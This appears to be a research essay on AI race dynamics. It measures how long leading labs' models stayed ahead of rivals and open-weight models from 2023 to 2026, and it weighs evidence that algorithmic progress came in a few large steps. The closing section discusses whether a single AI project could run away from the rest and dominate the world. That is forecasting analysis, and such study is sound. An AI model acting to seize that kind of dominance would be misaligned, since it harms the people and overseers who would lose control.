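### Why Google and Anthropic were not first to follow

Computing power didn't determine the order in which companies released reasoning models. Google and Anthropic had more of it than DeepSeek, and their base models were at least as good, but Google released its first reasoning model a month after DeepSeek did, and Anthropic released its first three months after DeepSeek.

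Amodei gives a reason in his essay why it did not. By early 2025 developers had spent so little on this kind of reinforcement learning that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million produced very large gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. A hundred times as many chips as DeepSeek used for R1 would have helped little at that stage. A company needed a team already working on the problem and managers who believed in it. DeepSeek had been publishing on reinforcement learning for mathematics since February 2024. According to the second-hand reports, OpenAI's other rivals had doubted before the release that its project was important.

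Release dates may also exaggerate how far behind the two companies were. A month before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, Amodei listed Anthropic among the companies that had already found that this training greatly improved performance. Anthropic chose to build reasoning into its main model as an optional mode, which takes longer than releasing a separate preview. It had also held back its first chat assistant in 2022. A small company with few customers risks less by releasing something rough. Such differences could easily explain the 29 days between DeepSeek's preview and Google's, and neither company has said when it first had a working model.

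Amodei expected the crossover to be brief. Companies were preparing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and later billions, on the reasoning stage, and he predicted that fewer could then keep up. The short lags after o1 are therefore evidence of how quickly rivals could match a method that was cheap to try. Rivals took a year or more to publicly match GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars from the start.

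## How long leading models kept their lead, 2023 to 2026

The five advances are famous because they were large, so their lags may not be typical. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a broader comparison, since it covers most of the important language models released since the start of 2023. Epoch AI used it to find which model had the highest score at each date, and how many days passed before another model beat it. These are the longest leads:

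| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

GPT-4 led for almost a year. Seventeen models took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. No model since o1 has led for longer than o1 did. Epoch AI dates o1 from the day programmers could build it into their own software, and counting from its launch on 5 December would add 12 days to its lead.

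### Why GPT-4 led for so long

Part of the reason was scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, about 67 times as much as for GPT-3 and five times Epoch's rough estimate for Claude 2, Anthropic's best model of mid-2023. At the H100 speed and 2025 rental prices used earlier for GPT-3, the final run would cost $29 million to $44 million. OpenAI probably paid more, because it trained GPT-4 in 2022 on older chips. OpenAI also kept the details secret, so rivals could not copy published settings as EleutherAI had done with GPT-3.

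GPT-4 remained the best model for a year partly because OpenAI was not trying very hard to beat it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI meant its next models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

The ECI scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026 give these dates for the first models to pass GPT-4:

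| Model | First to pass GPT-4 among | Release | ECI | Days after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | All rivals | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google's models | 14 May 2024 | 127.2 | 427 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Open-weight models | 23 July 2024 | 129.0 | 497 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Chinese models | 19 September 2024 | 129.1 | 555 |

Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4, whose score is uncertain by four or five points in either direction, so it is safer to say that Anthropic matched GPT-4 than overtook it. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores four points lower than the original. Claude 3 Opus was still the first rival to pass the update, but an open-weight model, Llama 3-70B, passed it in April 2024, three months before the larger Llama passed the original.

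OpenAI's private lead was longer than these dates suggest. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training in early August 2022, 218 days before its release. Claude 3 Opus came out 570 days after GPT-4 finished training. If Anthropic finished its model two to six months before releasing it, OpenAI's private lead was 13 to 17 months. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 was about 14 months.

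### When a company overtakes itself

The seven-week median understates how long developers stayed in first place, because a model's lead ends even when its own developer releases the next leader. On the September 2026 scores, the top model changed 17 times between GPT-4's release and June 2026, and in eight of those changes OpenAI replaced one of its own models. OpenAI led for 216 days in a row from April to November 2025, with four successive models, and for another 180 days from December. It had the highest-scoring public model about 80% of the time between March 2023 and September 2026, and Anthropic or Google had it the rest of the time.

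OpenAI's lead was usually small, but it was larger in late 2025. On 17 November, the best model from any other company was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 146.9. That is just below the 147.1 of o3, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. The next day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.1, nearly three points above OpenAI's best. Google can't have closed a seven-month gap in a day, so its unreleased work must have been much closer to OpenAI's than its released models were.

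### Computing a lag from two curves

To compare two groups of developers, one can plot each group's best score so far against time. Each plot looks like a staircase, with a step up whenever the group sets a new record. The vertical distance between the staircases is the gap in points. The horizontal distance is the lag, which is the time since the leaders first had the score that the followers have now:

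lag(t) = t − s, where s is the earliest date with F(s) ≥ O(t).

Here F(s) is the leaders' best score at date s, and O(t) is the followers' best score at date t.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which scores 157.3. The record-setting closed models before it were these:

| Closed model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
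| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |

GPT-5.4 Pro was the first closed model to reach 157.3. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, a lag of 133 days. It scored 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5. Reasoning models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year, so this gap equals a little over four months of progress, close to the measured lag. However, Moonshot planned to publish the weights only at the end of July, and counting to then would make the lag about 148 days.

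Kimi K3's estimated lag depends heavily on its exact score, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7. At 154.7, the first closed model to reach its score would be GPT-5.2 Pro, a lag of 217 days. At 159.7, it would be GPT-5.5 Pro, a lag of 84 days. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since errors in different models' scores tend to move together, but the lag for a single model is still a rough figure.

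The lag also depends on the date of measurement. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and the lag was 239 days. Kimi K3 cut the lag to 133 days, after which it grew by a day every day until the next open-weight record. An average over all days is therefore higher than an average over only the days when followers set records.

### The gaps by group

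In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months since January 2023. It found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity for October 2026. Epoch AI also compared Chinese and American models up to the end of 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured individual models using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

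| Followers | Period | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Average on the ECI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Daily average on the ECI, counting statistical ties as matches |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 6 months | The same, but a match needs a higher score |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Score of the best model, GLM-5.3, on a cybersecurity version of the ECI |
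| Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Daily average on the ECI, counting scores within one point as equal |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Time since proprietary models had the same score |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | The same |

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of a tie. Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average gap over the same months was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, which is closer to the stricter six-month figure.

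The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling behind, because the first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months. The difference between the figures for open-weight and Chinese models is also mostly due to method. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons cover largely the same models.

The 14-month maximum for China is the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. The first did so in May 2024 on the scores Epoch AI had when it made the comparison, but four months later on the recalculated scores of September 2026. No Chinese model had passed o3 when the comparison ended. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release, and Kimi K3 then reached a much newer level in 133 days.

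The best models have improved faster since o1, so a rival with the same lag in months is now further behind in capability. Four months in 2026 brought as much progress as nine months did in 2023.

### How much depends on the test

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and their work shows how much the choice of test can change how far behind the leading models it appears to be. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on two kinds of hacking problem. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. The second was a "cyber range", a simulated company network that the model had to attack in 32 steps without help. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) based its calculation on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult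 benchmarks.

| Test | Closed model at GLM-5.2's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| SemiAnalysis's tests of agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro (first to pass it) | 7 months |

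AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. Still, a model can do well on separate skills and then stall in a long attack, so a small lag on the short tasks may not mean a small lag on the networks. In 2025 AISI found open-weight models six to ten months behind in cybersecurity, so the gap seems to have narrowed somewhat. A Lyptus Research study covered by The Decoder put the gap in hacking ability at 5.7 months.

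Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, for example by training it on problems that closely resemble the test. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight benchmarks whose questions are secret. If tuning explains the difference, lags based on public benchmarks are about four months too short. Epoch AI gives such tuning as one reason its own estimate may be too low. Similarly, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on some of Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

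Extrapolating from one index is riskier still. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to open models' shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, by Raschka's figure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, could look closer in a plain ranking. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each.

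Cloutier and colleagues argue against using a single trend for the whole period, because models outgrow each set of benchmarks and new ones replace it. They split the period into three eras, chose benchmarks from each, and measured how long an open-weight model took to match an early leading closed model from that era.

| Era | Typical tests | Closed model | Open-weight match | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
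| Early scaling | School mathematics, trivia, short programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | Competition mathematics, expert questions | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Software engineering, web research | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The first catch-up time starts in March 2023, when OpenAI put GPT-3.5 Turbo on sale. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but three cases are very few for such a rule, and the choice of starting model affects the result. If the third catch-up time is measured from GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the start of that era, it is six months instead of 4.8.

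The first case is also doubtful. Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, scored 39.9 on SemiAnalysis's early tests, far below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. On the ECI it was level with that summer's version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so by that measure the catch-up took under five months instead of 17. But the argument for separate eras does not depend on the halving. When a company makes models good at a new kind of work, the gap in that work can reopen while an index full of older tests hardly changes.

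### Mythos and other unreleased models

All these lags are measured between public releases, so they exclude anything companies keep private. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software, citing the model's skill at hacking. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June.

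OpenAI may have reached that level within weeks. AISI names Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, as the two models behind some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. If the two were about equal, OpenAI's public lag was three weeks or less. AISI does not rank them in that analysis, so Mythos may have been better. Anthropic and OpenAI also look close on the ECI. Claude Fable 5 is less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro in the September scores, and an earlier calculation of the index put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead.

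Anthropic's private lead is harder to estimate. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. OpenAI must have finished GPT-5.5 before 23 April, so if it was equal to Mythos, Anthropic was less than ten weeks ahead. A comparison based only on public release dates would put OpenAI first by almost seven weeks.

Open-weight developers took longer to catch up. In July, AISI warned that it was unclear from their recent progress whether they could repeat the jump seen in Mythos and GPT-5.5. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, and counting back from 3 December gives 9 June, the day Fable 5 was released. So Ergo apparently reached Fable 5's general level within six months, though not necessarily its skill at hacking.

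In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the same famous conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, at about the same time. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions. According to the hypothesis, the time a computer needs to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of values to choose. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

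Anthropic's model had therefore produced the main idea ten days before OpenAI published, so this looks like a multiple discovery. It is good evidence that neither company's private models were far ahead of the other's in this kind of mathematics. A laboratory with a six-month lead would probably have solved the problem in the spring, if it had tried. But this is only one problem, and an idea already in the literature could have brought the solution within reach of both companies. People are also more likely to notice a coincidence like this than the problems that only one company's models can solve.

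### How many companies are near the front, and what it costs to join them

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had the top model on the ECI since GPT-4's release. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models. The group just behind the leaders is larger. At the start of September 2026, eight developers had a model at or above the level the leaders had first reached in early February:

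| Developer | Best model | ECI | When any model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 9 June 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 23 April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5 March 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 March 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 March 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5 February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 5 February 2026 |
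| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5 February 2026 |

This table probably understates Google's position, because Flash is the company's line of smaller, cheaper models. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, Artificial Analysis rated Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with GPT-6 Astra.

Developers rarely disclose what a model cost, but the cost can be roughly calculated from Epoch AI's compute estimates. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V4 Pro, released in April 2026, less than half of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. At the H100 speed and prices used earlier, that compute would cost $13 million to $20 million. If experiments and failed runs quadruple the cost, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3, the total is between $55 million and $80 million, before salaries. V4 Pro scored 149.2, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

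Some companies have spent far more. In an estimate it labels speculative, Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $700 million to $1 billion at those prices. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and never led the index. DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat it nine months later with about a fiftieth of the compute. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* likewise describes Moonshot as competing with OpenAI and Anthropic on "far, far fewer resources".

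A company with good engineers can therefore get within several months of the leaders for perhaps $100 million, partly because it can learn from what they have already released. Taking first place seems to cost much more, and no developer of open-weight models had done it on the ECI by September 2026.

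## How much of the progress came in a few large steps

Several groups of researchers have estimated how much AI methods improved over a decade or so, and some have divided the gain among the ideas behind it. Their findings range from fairly smooth progress to extremely lumpy progress, partly because some ideas help large models far more than small ones.

### Algorithmic efficiency since AlexNet

A new model may beat an old one because its developer used more training compute or better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures the improvement in methods alone, by comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same performance. A method that needs a tenth of the FLOP is ten times as efficient.

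Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained AlexNet and a series of later image-recognition networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to equal AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet went through the training pictures 90 times. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, matched AlexNet's accuracy in 4 passes, about 22 times fewer, and each pass took half as much arithmetic, so it needed 44 times less compute in total. Over those seven years, the compute needed fell by half about every 16 months.

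Five networks set efficiency records along the way. Gains of this kind multiply, so the shares in the last column compare their logarithms.

| Network | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 39% |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 | 2.6 | 25% |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 21 | 1.9 | 17% |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 25 | 1.2 | 5% |
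| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 44 | 1.8 | 15% |

This looks like the pattern Hanson described, with one moderately large step and several smaller ones. But the count starts at AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Hernandez and Brown considered this a serious omission. They argued that the first system to do something new may be a gain of 100 times or more over simply enlarging its predecessors, though nobody can afford to test this. Any measurement that starts with a breakthrough will make progress look smoother than it was over the whole period.

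The total is also sensitive to small choices. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes as after 90, and stopping training there would have reduced the gain from 44 to 30.

Machine translation improved in bigger steps. By the same measure, the transformer needed 61 times less compute than a recurrent system from three years earlier, and 9 times less than Google's own system from the year before.

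### How much of the gain came from the transformer

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the kind of formula that DeepMind researchers had fitted in 2022, in which loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Then they replaced N with

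N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year and a is a rate of improvement, and did the same for D with its own rate. A newer model thus behaves as if it had more parameters and more text than it really does. The best fit had the compute needed for a given loss falling by half every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, although no two models in the data differ by nearly that much. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the transformer, they estimated its contribution at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20% of the total gain, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate, so by this estimate the transformer was a big advance but most of the gain came from elsewhere.

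However, the formula assumes much of that smoothness. It has methods improving at a steady rate, with one jump allowed for the transformer, so it could not have detected three or four jumps. It also counts gains from better training text as gains from better algorithms, and assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that correcting this last assumption might reduce the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

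Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers and changed one component at a time. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps a network's internal numbers in a steady range, gave the largest gain, 1.87 times. A better optimiser gave 1.67, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. Small improvements also overlapped, and one set of four changes that should have multiplied to 3.55 gave only 1.33 together.

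They then compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the most common recurrent network before 2017. At the smallest scale they tested, the transformer with all its later refinements was only 7.9 times as efficient. The advantage grew as the models did. Training can remove only part of a model's loss, because no one can predict text perfectly, and for the removable part they found

- transformer: 86.2 / C⁰·⁰⁹³
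- LSTM: 39.7 / C⁰·⁰⁶⁷

where C is training compute in FLOP. Ten times more compute removes 19% of the remaining loss for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. To keep up with a transformer whose compute has grown tenfold, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase, and after six of them it is some 200 times larger than it was.

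Extended to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their results divide up like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing model size against training text as DeepMind proposed in 2022 | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

If this is right, most of the progress in training language models came in a few large steps. One design from 2017 accounts for nearly three-quarters of it. Much of the last row also comes from a single idea, the mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few sub-networks, as DeepSeek's V3 does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the part of this progress that doesn't depend on scale comes to only about 9% a year.

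The total is very uncertain. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, which implies roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP of training, so the table extends the trend to a budget about 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the study put it at 6,930. LSTMs have also had far less tuning at large sizes than transformers, and a better recipe might narrow the gap. The way the gain is divided is less uncertain than its size, since the transformer and the new balance made up most of it in every variation the researchers tried.

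### Why the same idea can look small or large

The two studies' estimates of the transformer's share, 20% and 72%, differ mostly because the studies treat growth in compute differently. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025, with nothing invented in between. A method like Ho's would count this as a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the added gain would come only from using transformers at a larger scale.

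Gundlach and colleagues also show, with their own models, that a single large step can look like steady progress for years afterwards. Their series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gets 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its efficiency advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

It can also look unimpressive when it first appears. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, dates from 2019. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains that researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only when models grew. Layer normalisation, by contrast, helped at every size. Gundlach estimates that the transformer's advantage was about 77 times at 2017 compute levels, so nobody at the time could have measured a gain in the hundreds. That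 may be one reason Google underrated it.

How big a step the transformer was depends on the budget, and there are at least three reasonable answers, about 8, 77 and 352. The transformer also complicates the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because the idea arrived all at once, as Yudkowsky would expect, but most of its benefit came later and gradually, as Hanson would expect.

Work from 2026 mostly accepts that scale matters in this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the finding conclusive and drops the usual assumption that better algorithms multiply compute by a fixed amount. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests the effect may be larger than Gundlach found, because in later experiments the gain from mixtures of experts was 7 or even 20 times, rather than 2, and grew with compute. It is much more tentative about reasoning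 training, where nobody has measured the gain at a range of sizes.

### Whether each advance is really a bundle

But a famous advance arguably gets the credit for many small improvements in hardware, data and engineering made around the same time. There is good evidence that such improvements add up.

Data may be the most neglected source of progress. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better training text. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining seven model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public collections of text from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. But they scored the models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions in English,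 which probably favours carefully chosen educational text, and they suspect that choosing text carefully matters less in large models. Their comparison also starts two years after the transformer, so it describes progress between large steps rather than the steps themselves.

Byrnes breaks down a similar case, the falling cost of matching GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. By early 2026, a program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering tuned to the machines, and 8 from better data. No single factor dominates, but he chose the numbers to fit the known total rather than measuring each one.

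Compute was the largest contributor to progress. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, relating each model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning to its training compute, developer and release date. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start, while methods shared by the whole field improved by a factor of 7.5.

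Compute has grown fairly steadily as developers have bought more chips and learned to run more of them together. But the analysis counts any gain that appears only when compute rises as a gain from compute, and the transformer's advantage is a gain of this kind. Almost every language model was a transformer by 2022, so the comparison can't show how well LSTMs would have done with the same spending.

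The transformer is the best test case for the bundle view because Gundlach and colleagues held most of the bundle fixed. They trained transformers and LSTMs on the same text, split into the same tokens, with similar tuning. They counted operations instead of hours, so faster chips didn't affect the comparison. They also built a "retro" transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017. If the small improvements accounted for most of the transformer's advantage, the retro version should have performed much like an LSTM.

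The result was ambiguous for the smallest models. The fitted curves make the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM and 1.33 times as efficient as the retro transformer, which implies that the retro transformer's 2017 design was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM. Individual training runs give ratios of 5.9 and 2.7, which imply a gain of only about 2 times. The trend with scale is clearer. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so the 2017 design accounts for about five-sixths of the improvement in the exponent.

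The bundle view therefore seems wrong about where the transformer's advantage came from, although the 2017 design itself combined attention with older parts such as shortcut connections. But the view correctly explains how that advantage became a gain in the hundreds. Developers had to train with vastly more compute, which took better chips, more money and years of engineering. Patel and Han suggest that much research on model design has been engineering of this kind, which lets developers use more compute without the training run breaking down.

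### Hanson's citation test

In his 2018 post, Hanson proposed using citations to check whether AI research is unusually lumpy. Important advances tend to get more citations, so a field with a few huge advances should have its citations concentrated on a few papers. He pointed to an article in *Science* which found that most disciplines have the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its papers should depart from that distribution, but Hanson expected them not to depart by much.

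Nobody seems to have published the full comparison. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has nearly all of them. As a baseline, *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) found an average Gini coefficient of 0.67 for papers from the same institution and 0.58 for papers in the same journal. At a typical institution, the most-cited quarter of papers received about three-quarters of the citations.

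*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), which compared the main AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, provides the closest thing to a result for AI. At ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, a few papers from 2014 to 2017 received exceptionally many citations, and the pattern weakened after 2020. This is roughly what we would expect for those years if deep learning advanced in a few large steps. But one new conference is weak evidence, and comparing AI conferences cannot show whether AI differs from fields such as chemistry.

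A proper test would also need to correct for preprints and for the field's growth. Machine-learning researchers rely heavily on preprints, and *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) found that citations are more unequal among preprints than in journals. Machine learning has also grown enormously, and Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020) showed with simulations that the Gini coefficient falls as the number of papers and citations rises, even if the field's actual inequality doesn't change. An uncorrected figure could therefore be too high or too low.

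Even a clear result would leave much of the argument unsettled. Hanson noted, though he thought it unlikely, that citations might follow the rank of an advance within its field instead of its size. If the best idea of the year gets a thousand citations whether it makes training twice or three hundred times as efficient, every field will have the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress is. Readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that companies keep their most valuable work secret. The reply there was that people who call AI lumpy rely on published results, so published results should be enough to test the claim. That was reasonable in 2018, but OpenAI has since released GPT-4 and o1 without publishing methods that anyone could cite.

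A wiki entry called *Lumpiness* raises the more basic problem that citations are very unequal in every field. If the usual distribution includes a few enormous successes, finding that AI is typical would not rule out another.

### "Two big lumps in a row"

Hanson's other criterion was two big lumps in a row, which he said would be stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero alone. He did not define how big or how close together they should be.

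The case that AI has met Hanson's test is stronger than it looked at the time. The transformer came out four months before AlphaGo Zero, so the field arguably already had two large steps in a row when Hanson wrote his post in March 2018. Hardly anyone could have known, because the size of the transformer's advance became clear only with larger models. For language models alone, Gundlach's two largest steps came one after the other, in 2017 and 2022, and account for 88% of the gain. Reasoning training followed, and on one science test it improved results about as much as a ninefold increase in GPT-4o's training compute would have. AlexNet had started the period with a result about three years ahead of trend.

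However, any list of the most famous advances from a twelve-year period will include some large ones. GPT-3 and ChatGPT are weak evidence for large steps, because GPT-3 was mainly a decision to spend more and ChatGPT mainly made existing abilities easier to use. The 2022 change in the balance between model size and training data was worth a factor of less than four. Ho estimates that the transformer equalled less than two years of ordinary progress. Seven years later, o1 was less than a year ahead of trend, and developers had made many small improvements in between.

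Much therefore depends on what counts as a large step. The transformer and reasoning training probably qualify if a step only has to be much larger than the other advances in its field, and in that case Hanson should move some way towards Yudkowsky's view. None of the five comes close to qualifying if a step has to put its discoverer many years ahead of everyone else.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson claimed that architecture had mattered little and that algorithms followed hardware. For language models, the first claim now looks wrong, because replacing the LSTM mattered more than all the other algorithmic changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted. The second has held up well, since most of the gain from that replacement appeared only as developers got more compute.

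## What the cases show about a future runaway project

The most obvious lesson to draw from the record is that no AI project will ever run away from the rest. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Leading developers have kept their advances to themselves for between a few weeks and about a year and a half.
2. Whatever kept those leads short will keep future leads short too.
3. A lead of that length is too short for a project to dominate the world.
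4. So no project will dominate.

People who make the argument often leave out the third step, which is the one the record supports least.

### Whether past leads were really short

The cases support the first premise well for leads that outsiders can see. The longest estimates for a private lead among the recent models are about 14 months for GPT-3 and 13 to 17 months for GPT-4. But a well-kept secret would not appear in the record. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of public-key cryptography. Academics discovered two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s. Until then, anyone measuring the lead from publications would have concluded that the academics were ahead.

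AI companies have more reason than a spy agency to reveal their progress, since they need customers and investors. The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models were close in capability. A government project could stay secret for longer, although its data centres would be hard to hide.

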